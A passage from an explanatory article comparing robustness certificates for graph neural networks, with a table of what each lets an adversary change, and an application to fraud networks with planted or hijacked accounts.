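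But dividing Cora-ML's 7,981 edges among 800 subgraphs leaves only about ten citations in each, so the artificial edges must come almost entirely from the papers' words and known labels. ST-GPA shows that a certified model can beat a simple neural network that ignores the graph, but it probably doesn't show that such a model can make much use of the original links. It also relies on homophily, which fraud networks may lack.

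### Comparing the certified sizes

The certificates protect against different changes, so a larger number does not necessarily mean a stronger guarantee.

| Certificate | What the adversary can change | What has to stay the same | Certainty | Example of a certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholten and colleagues | All features of a few nodes | All edges, model weights | 99% per prediction | At most 4 neighbours or 6 nodes two steps away, at the rates above |
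| Schuchardt and colleagues | Features and deleted edges | No new edges, model weights | Depends on the underlying certificate | 351 deleted words on average on CiteSeer |
| Lai and colleagues | Planted nodes with limited edges | Existing nodes and edges, model weights | 99% confidence | 81% of a group of targets, with 140 planted nodes on CiteSeer |
| Li and Wang, node-centric | Nodes, edges and features | Target's own features, model weights | Certain | 200 nodes and edges, with about 70% certified accuracy |
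| Gosch and colleagues | Edges and labels before training | All features | Certain | At most 400 edges with 800 subgraphs |

A planted account with 50 links counts as one change in Li and Wang's node-centric version, but would count as 50 edge changes under Gosch and colleagues' limit. Lai and colleagues' CiteSeer certificate would not cover it, because that certificate allows each planted node only four edges. Scholten and colleagues' limit is the closest to the example of hijacked accounts, since it counts existing nodes and lets the adversary rewrite all their features. However, it covers only a handful of hijacked accounts, and only if none of them makes a new payment.
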